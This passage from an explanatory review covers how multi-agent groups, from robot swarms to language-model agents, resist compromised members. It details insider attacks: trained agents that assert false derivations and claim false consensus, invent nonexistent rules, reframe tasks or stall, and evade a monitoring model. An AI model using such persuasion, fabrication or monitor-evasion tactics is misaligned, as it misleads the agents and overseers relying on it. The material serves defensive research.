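A simple count of offers doesn't satisfy the first condition. Suppose a team has five honest agents, B to F, and one compromised agent, A. The task needs three honest agents, and only B, C and D can help. Each agent acts if it counts at least four offers, including its own. A sends an offer to B and C but not to D. B and C count four and go, while D counts three and stays behind. Raising the threshold to five doesn't fix this, because A can cause the same split when four honest agents volunteer.

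The protocol repeats the count for a random number of rounds:

1. A shared source of randomness picks the number of rounds, which nobody learns until the last round arrives.
2. Every agent that wants to take part sends an offer to all the others.
3. In each round, an agent renews its offer only if it has just counted at least k + f offers, where f is the number of compromised agents to be tolerated. An agent that drops out can't return.
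4. When the rounds are over, each remaining agent acts if it counts at least k offers.

With k = 3 and f = 1, agents need four offers to continue and three to act. If A tries the same trick, D drops out. If there is another round, B and C can count at most three offers (their own two and A's), so they drop out too and nobody goes. The trick works only if A correctly guesses which round is the last before the decision, because three offers are then enough and B and C go without D.

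Mao and colleagues prove that the chance of a failure like this is no greater than the probability of the most likely number of rounds. If every number from one to five is equally likely, the bound is 20%, which is high for a task that could destroy a robot. If the range is one to twenty, the bound falls to 5%, but the agents must exchange more messages. The proof assumes that A can't find out the number in advance. An attacker that could read the source of randomness would succeed every time.

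A can still cancel the task when there are just enough volunteers, as it did when D dropped out early. To guarantee that the task goes ahead, at least k + f honest agents must volunteer. Including the f compromised agents, the group needs n ≥ k + 2f members, so it can tolerate at most (n − k)/2 compromised agents.

Mao and colleagues describe this as tolerating up to 50% malicious agents, compared with 33% for general agreement under the 3f + 1 bound. The advantage depends on k. If a task needs two of twenty agents, the formula allows nine to be compromised and the general bound allows six. If it needs seven of ten, the formula allows only one and the general bound allows three. The tolerance therefore approaches 50% only when the group is much larger than the task requires.

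The experiments used agents that had learned to play simple games. In one, predators had to catch prey together, and in another, agents had to reach the end of a hallway at the same moment. In two others, battles from the video game StarCraft II, the agents had to attack simultaneously. Mao and colleagues then stopped training the honest agents and trained attackers to send the most damaging messages they could. The table shows how much of their normal performance the honest agents kept under attack. One rival defence, AME, relies on the majority of messages, and the other alternates between training the agents and training the attackers.

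| Game | Honest agents | Attackers | Needed together | New protocol | AME | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators, one prey | 4 | 1 | 2 | 96.1% | 62.4% | 0% |
| Predators, one prey | 20 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Hallway | 3 | 1 | 2 | 96.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Hallway | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100% | 13.1% | training failed |
| StarCraft, four attacking units | 4 | 1 | 3 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 20.4% |
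| StarCraft, three attacking units | 3 | 1 | 2 | 51.5% | training failed | 6.2% |

In the last game, the protocol kept only about half of the normal performance. With k = 2 and f = 1, it guarantees an attack only when all three honest units are ready, and the enemy can shoot them while they wait. Caution can lower performance in other settings too. Mao and colleagues varied the safety margin, the f in k + f, against attackers that behaved at random. At one end of the range of attackers, a margin of zero scored 0.460 and a margin of two scored 0.162. At the other end, the margin of two did slightly better, scoring 0.461 against 0.433 for a margin of zero.

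They suggest that agents built on language models could follow the protocol if their instructions described it, and that an agent that misunderstood it would count as one of the f faulty agents the protocol can tolerate. These experiments didn't test that. If several agents shared a model and misread the instructions in the same way, they could reach that limit without any attacker.

### Swarms that choose by copying their neighbours

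Large swarms of cheap robots may not be able to keep lists of bids or count offers from everyone. Instead, each robot hears only its neighbours and adjusts its opinion until most of the swarm agrees. In *Keep calm and vote on*, Canciani, Talamali and colleagues (2019) studied how well such swarms choose the best of several sites when some robots are malicious.

They simulated 100 robots, up to 20 of them malicious, with two, four or six sites to choose from. A robot could remember one preferred site and tell its neighbours where it was, but not how good it was. Honest robots expressed quality by how often they spoke, so a good site got more advertising than a poor one. The swarm had decided when 80 robots preferred the same site. The malicious robots used one of three strategies:

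- Contrarians always backed the less popular option among the messages they heard, which slowed the decision down.
- "Wishy-washy" robots changed their opinion all the time, which could leave the swarm unable to decide.
- A "sect" of zealots kept promoting the same inferior site, which could make the swarm choose it.

Five zealots, 5% of the swarm, were enough to make most of the tested methods choose badly when there were four sites and the best was two and a half times as good as the one the zealots promoted. This was partly because the zealots sent messages at every step, while honest robots sent them less often when promoting a poorer site. Five robots can supply far more than 5% of the messages if the others send few. Zealots also never switch sites, but their messages may lead honest robots to start promoting the zealots' site.

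The swarm resisted the attack better when each robot followed the majority of the messages it received than when it copied one random neighbour. If 10% of messages promote the wrong site and errors are independent, a robot that copies one message at random is misled 10% of the time, while one that follows the majority of three is misled 2.8% of the time. But following the majority helps the attacker once most messages promote the wrong site. If 60% do, a robot that follows the majority of three is misled about 65% of the time.

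Another improvement is based on honeybee scouts, which can silence one another when choosing a new nest. In the robot version, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion drops its own and becomes undecided, and it adopts a new one only from a later message, so converting it takes two steps. Canciani and colleagues combined this rule with the majority rule, and the combination performed best in most of the cases they tested. A stricter method, in which a robot changed its opinion only if three random messages agreed, often failed to reach a decision even without an attack.

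They also ran 20 preliminary experiments in which 50 small physical robots called Kilobots chose between two options, with either no attackers or five contrarians. The results agreed with the simulations, but none of the physical experiments included zealots or more than two options.

None of these methods is designed to identify which robots are lying. A robot that remembers only its current opinion can't notice that the same neighbour has misled it repeatedly. In 2018, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo proposed that swarms deal with Byzantine robots through a blockchain, a record of signed entries that every participant can copy. A digest ties each entry to the earlier ones, so nobody can change past entries unnoticed.

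With such a record, a swarm can compare a robot's reports over time and ignore any robot that is repeatedly wrong. The signed entries can also expose equivocation. But the robots must stay in contact often enough to agree on one version of the record, and somebody must control who can join, or an excluded attacker will return under a new name. The record also can't show whether a site is as good as A reported, so another robot has to go there and measure it.

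## A persuasive insider among three honest language-model agents

Language-model agents discussing which worker should get a job may have little to go on except one another's arguments, whereas a robot that doubts a report about a site can go there and measure it. A compromised language-model agent can therefore do harm by arguing well. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do this and measured how far it could mislead three honest ones.

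### The insider's powers

In each round, the insider reads the others' messages, declares a choice and sends one message that everyone receives, so it can't tell different agents different things. It also can't look inside the honest agents' models.

The insider knows how many agents there are, who can message whom, and what is in the honest agents' system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. It also has records of the group's past discussions and can practise in a limited number of live ones. An agent that had worked in the group for months might well have such records, though perhaps not the prompts. The prompts' exact wording mattered little, since the insider kept about 90% of its effect when Ju and colleagues reworded them without retraining it.

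In the payroll vote, A could do harm with its vote alone. Here only the three honest agents' choices count towards the result, so the insider can do harm only by influencing them.

### Agreeing on a number

The simpler of the two tests is a game with no right answer, like negotiating a start time. Each of the four agents starts with a random whole number from 0 to 20. In each round, it sees the others' numbers and last messages, writes a short message and picks its next number. The three honest agents succeed if they all reach the same number within ten rounds.

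All three honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, but their instructions made one stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral. Ju and colleagues tested each kind of insider in five runs of 200 games.

| Insider | Games in which the honest agents agreed | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 8.9 points |
| Names random numbers | 30.4% | 8.2 |
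| Names 0 or 20, whichever is farther from the others | 24.4% | 7.0 |
| Untrained model with instructions to prevent agreement | 32.4% | 10.8 |
| Trained to choose numbers only | 23.2% | 7.7 |
| Trained to choose numbers and words | 14.0% | 4.2 |

The honest agents failed more than half the time even without an insider, presumably in part because one of them had instructions not to move far. Even an unskilled insider that always names the far end of the line does about two-thirds as much harm as the fully trained one. The last two rows give the best evidence for persuasion. Agreement fell by another nine points when the insider learned what to say as well as which number to name.

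An earlier paper from the same group, *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tried only the numerical part. Its agents ran on GPT-4o, and its attacker chose a number and put it into a ready-made sentence. The honest agents agreed in 95% of games without an attacker, 86% with an attacker that only had malicious instructions, and 83% with the trained attacker. Each figure covers 500 games, so the difference between the two attackers could easily be due to chance. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, the group agreed more often with the trained attacker present (96%) than without it (82%).

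Sun and colleagues call these results preliminary. Still, it matters for defenders that the attacker could work out the honest agents' temperaments from a single game and then did almost as well as when it knew them from the start.

### Voting on an answer

The second test is more like the payroll vote because it has a right answer. The four agents debate a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. In the first round they answer independently. In the next two they see one another's answers and arguments and can change their minds. Each honest agent then submits a final answer, and the majority of the three decides. One honest agent has instructions to be suggestible, and the other two are neutral.

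The researchers pick a wrong option at random as the insider's target. The insider openly backs that option in every round, so only its arguments can vary.

For comparison, Ju and colleagues ran five earlier attacks on the same 400 questions. One came from *When collaboration fails*, by Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues. The strongest was P-RL, which Bozdag and colleagues had trained to change a single listener's mind. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations for accuracy. The last two columns refer to a monitoring model that reads each finished debate and tries to name the insider.

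| Attack | Honest agents' accuracy | Monitor names the insider | Target option wins and the monitor misses the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% ± 0.2 | – | – |
| Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% ± 1.2 | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| P-RL | 42.8% ± 1.2 | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Ju and colleagues | 25.4% ± 0.9 | 13.0% | 68.5% |

In at least 68.5% of debates, two or more of the three honest agents ended up choosing the wrong option the insider had backed. Suppose persuasion worked equally well in a payroll vote among four agents, where assigning the job takes three votes. The insider, A, would add its own vote to those of the two agents it had convinced, and its candidate, Y, would get the job in at least 68.5% of ballots. The group satisfies the 3f + 1 bound and uses the right quorum, but neither protects it against honest agents changing their minds.

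The suggestible agent can't account for the whole effect. If the insider had fooled that agent every time and the two neutral agents never, average accuracy would have fallen only to about 46%, so the neutral agents must have been persuaded too. The suggestible agent may still have helped the insider by being easy to persuade first, because the neutral agents then saw two others backing the wrong option.

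Voting also barely improved the agents' accuracy without the insider. Individually they were right 68.9% of the time, and their majority was right 69.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 77% of the time, by the formula from the payroll example. But the three agents shared a model and had spent three rounds reading one another's arguments, so they were mostly right or wrong together. Under attack, individual and majority accuracy were again almost equal, at 25.4% and 25.6%.

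The new insider's lead over P-RL partly reflects the choice of questions. The new insider trained on MMLU-Pro, while P-RL trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen, Ju and colleagues found the two about equally effective. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions that neither had trained on, the honest agents scored 84.0% without an attack, 45.3% against P-RL and 33.7% against the new insider. The new insider's lead on MedQA was therefore about 12 points, compared with 17 on MMLU-Pro.

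### How the insider chooses its arguments

The insider uses a second model, trained on recorded discussions, to predict what each honest agent would say and choose next. The insider practised against this model, and in a live debate it uses the model's predictions to compare possible messages and send the one likely to do the most harm.

From the second round on, the imitation model predicted 82.7% of the honest agents' answers. The honest agents' own model, run again on the same text, predicted 84.7%, so the imitation model had little room to improve. A predictor that saw only the agents' past choices, not their words, was right 71.3% of the time.

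Malicious instructions alone, given to an untrained model with the same target, lowered the honest agents' accuracy only from 68.9% to 61.0%. Training the insider lowered accuracy to 31.9%, and letting it also compare messages during the debate lowered accuracy by another 6.5 points. This kind of attack therefore takes some effort but not much access. Ju and colleagues say it requires about 3,000 recorded debates and almost as many live ones, compared with about 52,000 live conversations for P-RL. A company that keeps transcripts of its agents' discussions has reason to guard them.

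The insider learned to present a derivation that seems to lead to the wrong option, assert that option confidently, and claim that the group has already agreed on it. On one question, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all three honest agents began with the correct answer, 10. The insider wrote out the addition, gave the total as 12 and declared a consensus. In the next round, one of the honest agents praised the calculation and switched to 12.

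That agent had started in a correct majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which covers several models, found that agents in this position ended up with the right answer more than 97% of the time in honest debates on logic problems. Testing a debating group without an attacker would therefore overstate how firmly its members hold correct answers.

Rewarding an agent only for changing minds may naturally lead it to make up claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small Qwen models trained this way against a stubborn listener. On a test set drawn from Old Bailey cases, they made up about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. An agent whose operator rewards it for getting its proposals accepted could conceivably start making up claims too, even with no attacker involved.

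The listeners also do not reliably favour whoever is right. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three honest models debated what was wrong with a plant. Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate of the three and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok-4.20's reasoning 324 times when changing a verdict.

### A monitor that believes the same arguments

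The monitor's 13% detection rate looks even worse given that it also flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates with no insider. If those false alarms were spread evenly across the four agents, each would be flagged about 5% of the time. On that assumption, the monitor was only about two and a half times as likely to flag the real insider as to flag any given agent in a debate without one.

However, this monitor was weak. It ran on the same model as the honest agents, read the transcript once, after the discussion had ended, and gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Ju and colleagues also didn't give it the correct answer. An argument that persuades the honest agents may well persuade a monitor built on the same model. A stronger model, or one with a calculator, would easily have worked out the sum above.

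### Other models, larger groups and other layouts

Ju and colleagues tested the insider in the number game, without retraining it, on honest agents running on six other models. The middle column shows the results for the untrained model with malicious instructions.

| Honest agents' model | Agreement, no insider | Agreement, untrained insider | Agreement, trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
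| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 43.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 43.2% | 26.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1% | 56.1% | 28.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 59.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |

Five of these models coordinated almost perfectly without an insider, but this didn't predict how well they would do with one. Model size didn't predict it either, since the trained insider harmed the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model far more than the 14-billion one. Gemma resisted every attack fairly well, for reasons that remain unclear.

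The debating insider also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four sets of questions it had never seen. On the sets covering graduate-level science and logical reasoning, the honest agents ended up at 20% and 22% accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options.

Neither adding honest agents nor allowing more rounds solved the problem. In the number game, with four to eight honest agents and 20 rounds, the insider lowered agreement by 24 to 33 percentage points at every group size. With eight, it fell from 48.7% to 22.9%. The results varied too much between runs to show whether larger groups are somewhat safer (the standard deviation was about 15 points for eight agents). After 50 rounds, more than 60% of the games with an insider still had no agreement, compared with 35% to 48% of the games without one. Kraidia and colleagues likewise found that extra agents,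 extra rounds and simple warnings in the prompt didn't reliably protect debates.

In the earlier arithmetic, extra honest voters made up for one hostile vote, but they don't weaken a message that reaches all of them.

Restricting who can hear the insider was more effective. Ju and colleagues connected five honest agents and the insider in different ways and gave them 20 rounds. When everyone could message everyone, the insider lowered agreement from 38.4% to 17.7%, though the effect varied widely between runs. In a star-shaped network, where all messages go through one central agent, agreement fell from 24.1% to 1.8% when the insider was at the centre. The group agreed 88.1% of the time, slightly more often than without the insider, when a stubborn honest agent was at the centre and the insider was at the edge.

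A company could copy that last arrangement by letting A talk only to a coordinator that doesn't change its answer. But the others would then tend to follow the coordinator whether or not it was right, and an attacker would know which agent to compromise.

### Filters that hide suspicious messages

Ju and colleagues also tested three defences adapted from research on Byzantine faults, all of which hide some messages from the honest agents. W-MSR removes outlying answers, CP-WBFT hides messages from agents that are less confident than the agent reading them, and SAC drops replies that a model scores as unreliable. The table shows agreement in the number game and accuracy in the debate.

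| Defence | Number game, no insider | Number game, insider | Debate, no insider | Debate, insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 14.0% | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | – | 23.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 13.8% | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 25.1% | 13.7% | 68.3% | 36.8% |

W-MSR did best, recovering nearly half of the accuracy that the debating group had lost because of the insider. It drops the dissenting answer with the least support. That should exclude the insider's answer while no other agent agrees with it, but probably not once the insider has persuaded another agent, or if the honest agents disagree from the start.

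CP-WBFT shows why a defence needs testing under attack. It raised agreement in the number game from 45.8% to 71.5% without an insider, but made no difference when the trained insider was present. SAC made agreement harder even for an entirely honest group.

### Training honest agents to hold their ground

The defence that worked was adversarial training, which retrains the honest agents. Ju and colleagues ran the insider against them and collected several possible replies to each attack. They then trained the agents' model to prefer replies whose answer matched the one the same agent had given at the same point in a debate without the insider. This training never reveals the correct answer, so it teaches the agent only to resist the insider's influence.

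The retrained agents scored 68.8% against the insider (standard deviation 1.7 points), up from 25.4%. Against P-RL, which was not used in their training, they scored 68.1%, up from 42.8%. Without an attack, their accuracy rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%.

To use this defence, a company must build a capable insider of its own and be able to retrain the model its agents run on, which rules out many commercial models. The result also covers only one small model in the debate task. More seriously, nobody retrained the insider against the hardened agents. A real attacker with transcripts of these agents' discussions could look for arguments that still work.

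An agent that learns to resist persuasion might also ignore a good correction. The small rise in attack-free accuracy is reassuring, but the agents in those debates all ran on the same model, so the result doesn't show how a hardened agent would respond to another agent that had knowledge it lacked.

### Would stronger models resist?

Qwen3.5-9B is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and the insider was smaller still, with four billion parameters. Evidence on larger models comes mostly from conversations between one persuader and one listener. Size alone was not much protection for GPT-4o in this setting. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that three rounds of misleading persuasion cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro by about half, from 55.9% to 27.3%.

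Models that reason at length before answering seem to resist persuasion better. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that eight of nine such models kept their correct answers under repeated pressure significantly better than GPT-4o, though the effects were small to moderate. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. When a model's first answer was correct, thinking reduced the rate at which others talked it out of that answer by an average of 3.4 points in one set of tests and 10.4 in another. But persuaders were also more convincing when they shared their thinking with the listener.

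The honest agents in the debate had no such chance to think at length. Their instructions limited each argument to three sentences, and they had no tools or documents for checking claims. Agents choosing a worker for the payroll job could look up X's record, which should make them harder to mislead. But choosing between two workers is partly a matter of judgement, and *Reasoning or Rambling?* found models easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. None of these experiments involved assigning tasks, so the 68.5% figure can't be used as an estimate for a payroll vote.

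### Four kinds of hidden sabotage

An insider can also do harm without pushing for a plainly wrong answer. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, gave one agent in a group secret instructions for one of four kinds of sabotage. In the payroll vote, they might look like this:

- **Suboptimal fixation.** A keeps recommending Y as the safer or simpler choice, without ever calling X unsuitable.
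- **Reframing.** A shifts the discussion from who should handle the records to who could start soonest.
- **Fake injection.** A cites a company rule that doesn't exist, and the others treat it as established fact.
- **Execution delay.** A keeps raising minor concerns and asking for further checks.

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and worked on 100 questions from each of six test sets. The table shows results for groups that discussed each task as equals and then voted. The accuracy columns cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). Their standard deviations are roughly two to five points. Tokens are the small units of text that models process and operators usually pay for.

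| Sabotage | General knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | Tokens per knowledge question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 96% | 84% | 6,503 |
| Suboptimal fixation | 73% | 85% | 74% | 7,664 |
| Reframing | 79% | 89% | 51% | 7,279 |
| Fake injection | 76% | 67% | 55% | 6,971 |
| Execution delay | 83% | 95% | 77% | 10,941 |

Fabricated authority and reframing did the most harm in programming, where a made-up software library or a slightly altered problem is enough to spoil the result. Delay barely affected the knowledge and mathematics scores but increased token use by 68% on the knowledge questions. Delay would matter more in a vote with a deadline, because A could keep the others talking until the deadline passed.

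When a coordinator handed out the work instead, fake injection lowered the programming score by 11 points rather than 29. Xie and colleagues suggest that an ordinary member has less influence in such a group, but warn that the group may be very vulnerable if the coordinator is the saboteur.

They also built a detector, AgentXposed, which needs only the agents' visible messages. It estimates each agent's personality from its writing, including a trait that covers honesty, and watches for changes as the work proceeds. It then questions the agents in a way modelled on a police interrogation technique. In the groups of equals, it performed as follows:

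| Sabotage | Saboteurs caught | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 74% | 82% |
| Fake injection | 68% | 78% |
| Reframing | 66% | 78% |
| Execution delay | 56% | 76% |

The detector did much better against crude attacks, catching up to 95% of agents that stated false facts outright or had openly sinister personalities. It had the most trouble with agents that stalled, since an agent that asks for one more check looks much like a careful honest agent. About a fifth of its accusations were wrong, even though the researchers ran it on discussions that contained a saboteur. In ordinary use, most discussions would contain none, so a larger share of its accusations would fall on honest agents.

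Xie and colleagues then tried two responses to suboptimal fixation. Removing the accused agent raised accuracy by around ten points in several of the knowledge and arithmetic tests but lowered it in programming, perhaps because the group needed the extra member. Reminding the agent of its proper role usually helped less but raised programming scores by two to four points.

Removal is riskier in a group of three. If the company correctly removes A from the payroll vote and still requires two votes, B and C must agree before anyone gets the job. If the detector flags B by mistake, only A and C are left. X then can't get the job, and Y gets it whenever C votes for Y, either by mistake or because A persuades it to.

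## One stubborn agent: a model of how influence spreads to other voters

The trained insider had to learn which arguments would work on its listeners, but an attacker may not need that skill. If honest agents move towards what the others say, an agent that never moves will pull them towards its own position. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes this pull with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to explain how people in a group change their opinions. The model can be used to calculate when a single stubborn voter will persuade the others.

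### The update rule

In the payroll vote, let an agent's opinion be the probability it gives to Y being the better worker. An opinion of 0 means that the agent is certain of X, and an agent votes for Y if its opinion is above one half when the discussion ends. After each round, every agent updates its opinion:

new opinion = (1 − λ) × initial opinion + λ × weighted average of the others' current opinions

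The initial opinion is what the agent believed before it heard from the other agents. For a language model, this depends on its training, its instructions and what it has read. The agent's susceptibility, λ, ranges from 0, where the agent never changes its opinion, to 1, where it gives its initial opinion no weight. The trust weights in the average add up to 1 and describe how much the agent listens to each of the others.

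Abedini and colleagues add a third term, for the agent's own opinion in the previous round. This term makes the agent's opinion change more slowly, but the final opinion depends only on the ratio of the other two weights. An agent that gives 20% of the weight to its initial opinion, 40% to its previous opinion and 40% to the others' opinions reaches the same final opinion as an agent without the third term and with λ = 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67.

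According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), the opinions settle if every agent has some attachment to its initial opinion and can influence every other agent, directly or through others. Each final opinion is then a weighted average of the initial ones.

### Three agents, one of them immovable

Suppose A holds opinion 1 and never moves. B and C start at 0, have the same susceptibility and split their trust equally between the other two agents. B and C then always share the same opinion, x, which stops changing when

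x = λ(½ × 1 + ½ × x), or x = λ/(2 − λ).

| λ | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Final opinion of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |

B and C switch to Y if λ is above 2/3. At λ = 0.8, all three agents vote for Y, while at λ = 0.5, X wins by two votes to one.

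B and C's opinions after round 1 reflect only A's direct influence. Any later shift comes from B and C repeating a weaker form of A's view to each other. At λ = 0.8, A's direct influence moves them only to 0.40, and this repetition moves them past 0.5. At λ = 0.7, they don't pass 0.5 until round 3, so a company that stopped the discussion after two rounds would still get the right result.

The λ at which B and C switch depends on how sure they are at the start. If they begin at 0.2 instead of 0, they switch once λ exceeds about 0.55.

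Abedini and colleagues instead consider an attacker to have taken over when its initial opinion makes up more than half of the group's average final opinion, counting the attacker itself. With three agents and equal trust, this happens when λ exceeds 0.4. But at λ = 0.4, B and C think Y has only a 25% chance of being the better worker, and both still vote for X. They switch to Y only when λ exceeds 2/3, so that is the threshold to use for a vote.

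### When influencing one agent is enough

A already has one of the two votes it needs. Suppose C stays at 0, perhaps because it has checked X's record and disregards what the others say. B then settles at λ times the share of its trust that it gives A. At λ = 0.8, B switches only if that share is more than 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If B trusts A and C equally, it can never pass 0.5, however susceptible it is.

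C can help A without changing its own vote if C moves a little. Suppose B's susceptibility is 0.9 and C's is 0.4, with equal trust. C moves from 0 to 0.32 and still votes for X. But because of that shift, B settles at 0.59 instead of 0.45 and votes for Y, which wins by two votes to one.

Real groups can be at least this uneven. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, which involved no attacker, Qwen-VL cited another model's reasoning as its grounds for changing a verdict 1,206 times. GPT-4.1 did so 267 times and Grok-4.20 only 27 times, so an attacker in such a group would know to target Qwen-VL.

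Who can talk to whom also changes the threshold. In the table, all trust is equal and everyone except A starts at 0.

| Who talks to whom | B's final opinion at λ = 0.8 | C's final opinion at λ = 0.8 | Y wins if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B and C talk only to A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A and C talk only to B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Everyone talks to everyone, C never moves | 0.40 | 0 | never |

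When A is in the middle, B and C hear only A. When B is in the middle, A can reach C only through B, and C doesn't switch at λ = 0.8. A still wins, because B's vote is enough. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that persuasion among language models also decays along a chain of agents, though in a more complicated way.

### How well the equation fits language models

Abedini and colleagues ran discussions among four, six or eight agents, one of them an attacker. Either all the agents could talk to each other, or all messages went through one central agent (a star network). The agents answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, in which they had to pick the right software tool for a request. ToolBench is fairly close to task assignment, although the agents saw only the tools' names.

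The attacker had no special training. Its instructions told it to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view, and it ran on a model as capable as those of the honest agents. It had no information about the honest agents' instructions or the layout of the network. Over ten rounds, the agents reported their estimates of how likely each of the five options was to be correct.

After the discussions, the researchers looked for the weights in the equation that best reproduced the agents' stated opinions. The agents themselves did not use the equation. The researchers measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that the equation accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also fitted the weights to the discussion up to round 7 and used them to predict rounds 8 to 10. The table gives the results for ToolBench, and those for CommonsenseQA were similar.

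| Model | R², all rounds fitted | R², rounds 8–10 predicted | Typical error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.982 | 0.962 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.978 | 0.968 | 5 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.976 | 0.945 | 7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.947 | 0.903 | 10 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.944 | 0.899 | 10 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.851 | 0.766 | 18 points |

The last column is the square root of the reported mean squared error, in percentage points of probability. An error of 18 points could easily put an agent's probability on the wrong side of 50%.

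These figures probably overstate how well the equation predicts opinions. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so assuming that they stayed where they were in round 7 might also have predicted the last three rounds well. More importantly, the honest agents had instructions on how far to shift their beliefs. Highly agreeable agents were to shift 70–80% of their belief when another agent gave almost any reason, and moderately agreeable ones 30–40% when it exposed a real flaw. If an agent obeys such instructions, its opinion changes will resemble those of a linear equation. Agents without these instructions may fit the equation less well, although Abedini and colleagues describe the behaviour as organic.

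The fitted weights also leave out much of what makes an attack work. In one discussion, a user wanted to send a text message, and all five honest agents began with the right tool, SMS_v2. The attacker, connected only to the hub of a star-shaped network, argued that the obvious name was a trap and that the right tool was called petFood. The hub accepted this after one round and the others after two, and none of them changed back. In the published excerpt, the hub's stated belief in petFood rises from 10% to 80% in one round. If the other honest agents were also at about 10%, the equation can produce such a jump only if the hub gave the attacker nearly four-fifths of the weight. Equal trust in its five neighbours would have given the attacker one-fifth. So even if the model fits a discussion well afterwards, a company can't use that fit to predict how much weight its own agents will give to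 a clever argument.

Language models also drift in ways the equation leaves out. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found biases that didn't depend on the agents' initial opinions and added a separate term for them. It also discusses agents that listen more to those who already agree with them, a behavior that fixed trust weights can't represent.

The equation did predict how the layouts ranked by vulnerability. Abedini and colleagues measured the share of honest agents that the attacker moved from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. In groups of six, the average was 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% when everyone could talk to everyone, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star.

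### Making the honest agents more stubborn

Lowering λ is the most direct remedy, and a company can try to do this by telling its agents to check claims before accepting them. Abedini and colleagues varied the honest agents' instructions to make them more or less agreeable and persuasive. The table shows the percentage of honest agents misled on CommonsenseQA in groups of six where every agent could talk to every other. The paper's caption labels one of the settings "stubbornness", but the results and the paper's argument make sense only if it means agreeableness.

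| Honest agents' instructions | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-235B | Ministral-3-14B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly agreeable, unpersuasive | 97% | 41% | 70% | 3% |
| Moderately agreeable, unpersuasive | 63% | 21% | 69% | 9% |
| Highly agreeable, moderately persuasive | 92% | 28% | 61% | 4% |
| Moderately agreeable, moderately persuasive | 25% | 6% | 70% | 8% |

For Gemini and Qwen3, the two changes together removed most of the damage. They had little effect on Ministral, the smallest model. GPT-5 mini's agents did slightly worse when they were less agreeable, which contradicts the theory. The same happened with GPT-OSS-120B on both sets of questions. An agreeable agent may simply join the majority, which in these groups is honest at first. A linear average can't capture that, because it gives the attacker its share of influence however outnumbered it is.

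Stubbornness can help even when there is no attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each distort opinions slightly when passing them on in words. In groups with no attachment to their initial views, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups that stayed anchored to their initial views ended much closer to where they should have been.

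Making agents less susceptible also makes it harder for honest agents to agree. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but don't quantify it, which the three-agent model can do. Suppose all three agents are honest and equally susceptible, and that B starts at 1 while the other two start at 0. B settles at (2 − λ)/(2 + λ) and the others at λ/(2 + λ). B adopts the majority view only if λ is above 2/3, which is also the level at which an immovable attacker wins over both honest agents. In this model, any λ low enough to stop the attacker also stops an honest dissenter from joining the majority.

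If two votes decide, the dissenter does no harm. If the company requires all three, the group is deadlocked.

A further problem arises if B is the one who is right. The other two never go above one third, so an open-minded agent that has found a serious problem with X can't convince them unless they trust it more than they trust each other. An immovable liar can convince them without that extra trust. The equation doesn't include the quality of an argument, so it can't describe the agent a company would most like to have, one that resists bad arguments and accepts good ones.

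### Adding agents or rounds

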